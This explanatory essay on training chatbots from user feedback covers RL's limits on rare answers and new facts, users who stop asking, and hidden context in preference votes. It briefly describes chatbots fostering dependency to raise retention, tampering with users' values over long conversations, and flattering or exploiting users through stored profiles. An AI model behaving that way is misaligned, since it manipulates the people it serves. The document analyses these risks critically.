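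A chatbot can also keep people coming back by making them dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its words almost unchanged and returned at once for the next message, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Those conversations were very successful as measured by retention. The same people might return less often to a chatbot that taught them to write their own messages.

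Some products do collect real hindsight, meaning signals about what happened after the user relied on the answer. A shop can see which televisions customers return, and Cursor can see whether its edits stay in the code. These signals miss mistakes that nobody notices, and they can't reveal feedback tampering. If months of conversation have changed what a person values, she will judge the results by her new values and may be satisfied. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short version, so their results don't show what a better method would learn over months.

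## What user feedback cannot supply

Even an honest rating given with full hindsight applies only to an answer the model gave to someone who asked. Ratings therefore can't supply answers the model never gives, and they include nothing from people who have stopped asking. Training also reduces the ratings to one score per answer, which is a problem when users want different things from the same prompt.

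### Answers the model rarely gives

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. A rare answer can become likely, but only if it earns a much higher reward than the others. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.001 and all other answers earn the same lower reward, it needs a reward lead $\Delta r$ of about $6.9\beta$ to reach even odds, because $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ must equal 0.999 ÷ 0.001, or 999.

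The model also has to produce the right answer before training can reward it. If it writes four answers to each prompt, as in Meta's heart experiment, and each has a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.999^4$, about 0.4%.

| Starting probability | Reward lead needed for even odds | Prompts in which four samples include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2β | 1 in 3 |
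| 0.001 | 6.9β | 1 in 250 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8β | 1 in 250,000 |

As an answer gets rarer in the model's output, the reward needed to teach it grows slowly, but the wait for it to appear grows in proportion to its rarity, so the wait is usually the stricter limit. The wait is even longer in a live product, where users normally see only one reply. An answer with a probability of 0.001 reaches one user in 1,000, and if 2% of users react, the developer gets on average one reaction to it per 50,000 conversations. That user also has to recognise the answer as right, which is hard for someone who didn't already know it.

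### Does training reach beyond the starting model?

The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so training on one prompt can change the answer to another. We therefore need experiments to find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Most of these experiments use checkable rewards, which are more accurate than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a limit found with checkable rewards probably applies to user feedback too.

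*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it, with 128 attempts at each problem. The starting models could also solve nearly every competition problem that their trained versions could.

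A model given 128 attempts at a problem might sometimes guess the right number. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers to the hardest school-level problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model had solved.

Later work has found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

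Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that the changes RL makes to a model can be small. They had an untrained model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 competition problems. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own.

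Other experiments have found that training expanded what models can solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that had never solved certain hard programming problems suddenly learned to after training that first gave partial credit and then rewarded only full success. *CurveRL* (2026) changes how much each prompt counts in training, and in nine of ten comparisons its models beat their starting models at every number of attempts, up to several hundred. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, reports that its model did better in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are a weak test of what the starting model can solve, though, since a solution with a 2% chance per attempt would fail to appear 72% of the time.

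One explanation for much of this disagreement is that a model can build a new solution from steps it already knows. A model that gets each step of a four-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.8% of attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it solves the whole problem in 41% of attempts without learning any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities this way, and this may be how hints about faulty steps improved reasoning in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

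Even combining skills a model already has may require examples first. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to chain more sub-problems together if its fine-tuning data had included two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part alone. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four text operations. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, while a model that first learned from composed examples reached 40–48%, and then 50–61% with reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that the outcome depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task.

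### Recalling a fact and learning one

A model can piece together a new skill from steps it has mastered more easily than it can a new fact. It can't work out a clinic's new telephone number this way, so unless it has some trace of the number, it is guessing.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how reinforcement learning affects accuracy on plain factual questions. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without written reasoning, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, rose from 30% to 46% for the Llama model, with similar gains for the other two. DPO on the same data raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

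The gains came mainly from facts the models could already produce sometimes. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions the model had been getting wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. Training brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models scored around 4–5%.

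Training on only the questions whose answers had never appeared in 128 samples still produced 83% of the full gain, which complicates the argument from the 0.4%. An answer with a probability of 0.001 will be missing from 128 samples 88% of the time, so the model could still produce many of these answers, though rarely. With 10,000 such questions and four samples each, about 40 right answers turn up in every pass through the data, and rewarding them improves recall on other questions too. The 0.4% makes learning slow, but a developer with many questions and a reliable reward can overcome this.

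User feedback does not provide a reliable reward. Yang, Zang and colleagues had the correct answer to every question and used a language model to compare each reply with it. When they replaced that comparison with a word-for-word match, which missed correct answers phrased differently, most of the gain disappeared. Users who ask about a fact usually don't have the correct answer to compare the reply with.

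### Putting new facts in

A user who knows a fact, such as a date of birth, may correct the model, and the developer can fine-tune on the corrected answer. This adds information to the training data, but teaching facts by fine-tuning has a drawback.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on questions about people, places and works. They called a fact unknown if the model had never given it in 170 attempts, and varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it got worse at questions it had previously answered correctly.

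Accuracy fell most when all the training facts were unknown to the model and training continued until it had memorised them. On questions the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 55.8%, compared with 95.5% after equally long training on a natural mixture of known and unknown facts. Stopping early kept accuracy at 95.6% even with only unknown facts, but by then the model had learned few of them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the errors may arise because newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

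Gekhman and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, though they suggest their findings may extend to DPO. A few corrected dates in a large training set would probably do little harm, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on users' corrections as the main source of new knowledge.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent in two phases. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an existing open model with about a trillion parameters, on a large collection of mostly code to improve the model's knowledge. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions to improve the model's reasoning and ability to carry out long tasks.

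To check whether continued pretraining helped the reinforcement learning that followed, Cursor gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of it, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase, the higher the reward it later reached. Three versions of one model are limited evidence, but the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled academic study, found that adding a similar stage before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training, with the same total computing budget.

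Cursor also reports that its reinforcement learning raised both average performance and the best result out of several attempts, unlike in the models Yue and colleagues studied. The company thinks this shows that training widened the range of problems the agent could solve. This is consistent with the limit on facts, because coding tasks mostly require combining steps, and the agent can run commands to see what works.

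Pretraining can't keep up with facts that change weekly, such as a clinic's opening hours, so the model has to look them up. Composer 2, for example, can search both the user's code and the web. The model can't produce the clinic's new hours from memory, but it can already issue a search, so training on feedback can make searching more likely. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly shifted a search agent towards those of its existing strategies that led to correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning largely replaced the agent's existing strategies, and on one category of questions the agent newly failed more problems than it newly solved.

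Users' ratings are a poor guide to when a model needs to search. If a model confidently guesses a shop's opening hours, the user can't tell the guess from a checked answer until they find the shop closed. A developer can instead reward the model for answers that match the page it should have consulted.

### Requests that stop coming

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 900 write in English and 100 in Tagalog, and the developer makes no changes to it. Each month, it satisfies 80% of the English speakers but only 20% of the Tagalog speakers, and 60% of the Tagalog speakers stop using it.

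| | Start | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 900 | 900 |
| Tagalog speakers | 100 | 6 |
| Satisfied users | 74% | 80% |

Satisfaction has risen by six points because the dissatisfied users have left. A model retrained on the latest month's feedback would have almost no Tagalog to train on, and would probably get worse at it. Inverse-propensity weighting, which gives rare reactions more weight, could make the remaining six people count for more, but it cannot help a group that sends no messages.

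People who keep using a chatbot can still stop asking for help with tasks it does badly. Someone who has twice received a garbled summary of a spreadsheet might stop pasting in spreadsheets but still use the chatbot for emails. In the logs, she then looks like someone with no interest in spreadsheets. Retraining the model to keep up with changes in user requests doesn't help, because it follows the requests people make now.

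Direct evidence on the size of this problem is thin, since the logs that researchers study have the same gap. The best indications come from comparing the users who do appear in them. Zhang and colleagues, studying personalisation, found that many WildChat users talked only about coding and many others tried the service briefly. They extracted facts about each user and scored how much users differed from one another, with higher scores meaning more variety. A plain sample of WildChat users scored 0.656, within the range for synthetic users from earlier research (0.649 to 0.706). Filtering the users and deliberately picking varied ones raised the score to 0.737.

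A developer can recover some variety by choosing which users to learn from, but only among people who are in the log. For others, she has to commission data, as OpenAI did for the first InstructGPT. She could hire Tagalog speakers to write prompts and judge answers, or ask people who closed their accounts what they had wanted.

Developers who follow demand too closely will miss the tasks that users have stopped giving the agent. Cursor chose its reinforcement learning tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, which is a sensible way to serve current customers but gives little weight to those abandoned tasks. Its internal benchmark, CursorBench, has the same limitation because its tasks come from sessions in which Cursor's own engineers already thought the agent was worth using.

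### When users want different answers

Now suppose every user is present, sincere and well informed, but they disagree. Users ask a chatbot how to apply for a building permit. For 60% of them, a short answer is slightly better, worth 1 compared with 0 for a long one. The other 40% have complicated cases and need the long answer, which is worth 5 to them, compared with 0 for the short one.

If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the short one wins by 60% to 40%. But the long answer's average benefit is 2.0 (0.4 × 5), more than three times the short answer's 0.6 (0.6 × 1).

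A reward model trained on these votes has the same bias. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short answer's reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy writes the short one 98% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed this problem in general. They call anything that affects people's choices but isn't visible to the reward model hidden context. In the example, the hidden context is whether the user's case is complicated. They proved that a standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons of all pairs of answers, ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

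$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$.

This is a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more, the ranking can depend on which other answers are in the set. For example, a third reply to the permit question might contain only a link to the city's website. The 60% prefer the short answer to the long one and the long one to the link, while the 40% prefer the long answer to the link and the link to the short one. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The long one beats the short one 40% of the time and the link 100% of the time, an average of 70%, so it now ranks first even though everyone's preference between the short and long answers is unchanged.

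Voters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretended to prefer the link to the long answer, the long answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win again.

The gap between votes and benefit depends partly on how people vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each person always picks the answer that is better for them. If people instead made mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model describes, they would often pick the other answer when their preference was mild, but rarely when it was strong. The table shows the results for the permit example and for a version in which only 20% need the long answer.

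| Share who need the long answer | Average benefit, short | Average benefit, long | Votes for long, no mistakes | Votes for long, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 40% | 56% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 20% | 41% |

If users sometimes vote by mistake, the long answer wins the original case. If the minority shrinks to 20%, the long answer still loses, even though it is better on average. Each person gets at most one vote per comparison, no matter how much depends on the answer.

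More data doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because very different strengths of feeling can produce identical votes. Votes and benefit agree when the hidden differences are random noise that affects every answer alike, but they diverge when a group has a particular need. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for students from low-income families. Training on their preferences would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the few who need them.

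Asking people how much an answer helped them, rather than which one they prefer, would give the missing information. The paper shows that a model fitted to such scores recovers the average. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who learned that strong feelings count for more would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Finding out who is asking

The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer rather than a single number. A wide range shows developers that people disagree. The researchers tested the model on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the model wasn't given the criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers scored each reply by the bottom of the range their model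 predicted, that share fell to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

This protects against replies that some people would strongly object to. It doesn't settle the permit question, because each answer is useless to some users. Settling it requires knowing who is asking. If the chatbot gave the short answer to the 60% and the long one to the 40%, the average benefit would be 2.6, more than either answer achieves alone.

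Personalisation tries to do this by inferring what a user needs from her earlier conversations. Current systems do it poorly, judging by the three steps that Zhang and colleagues tested with human annotators. The first step is to extract facts about the user. Annotators doubted or rejected considerably more of the facts when the model extracted them from real conversations than from synthetic ones. Most often, the model had inferred too much from too little evidence, such as concluding that someone was learning French from one request for a translation. In other cases, it mistook the content of a task for information about the user, such as attributing a fictional job applicant's work experience to her.

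The second step is to decide which facts matter for the current prompt. Each annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant, whereas the language models picked 40–60%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so polling several models wouldn't have revealed the error. The last step is to write the tailored answer, which was often no better than a generic one.

Training on human judgements helped with the first two steps. In a trial with 250 facts, a small classifier flagged doubtful facts for the model to revise, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. Reinforcement learning on annotators' relevance judgements raised a 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct picks from 27% to 61%.

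The simplest way to get hidden context is often to ask the user. A chatbot could reply to the permit question with "Is this for a simple repair or a new building?", and a settings page could let people say once that they like short answers. Neither requires guessing or the kind of stored profile that can make a model more agreeable or help it find a user's weak points. But a reward based on reactions such as hearts discourages questions, so a developer who wants the chatbot to ask them would have to reward them separately.
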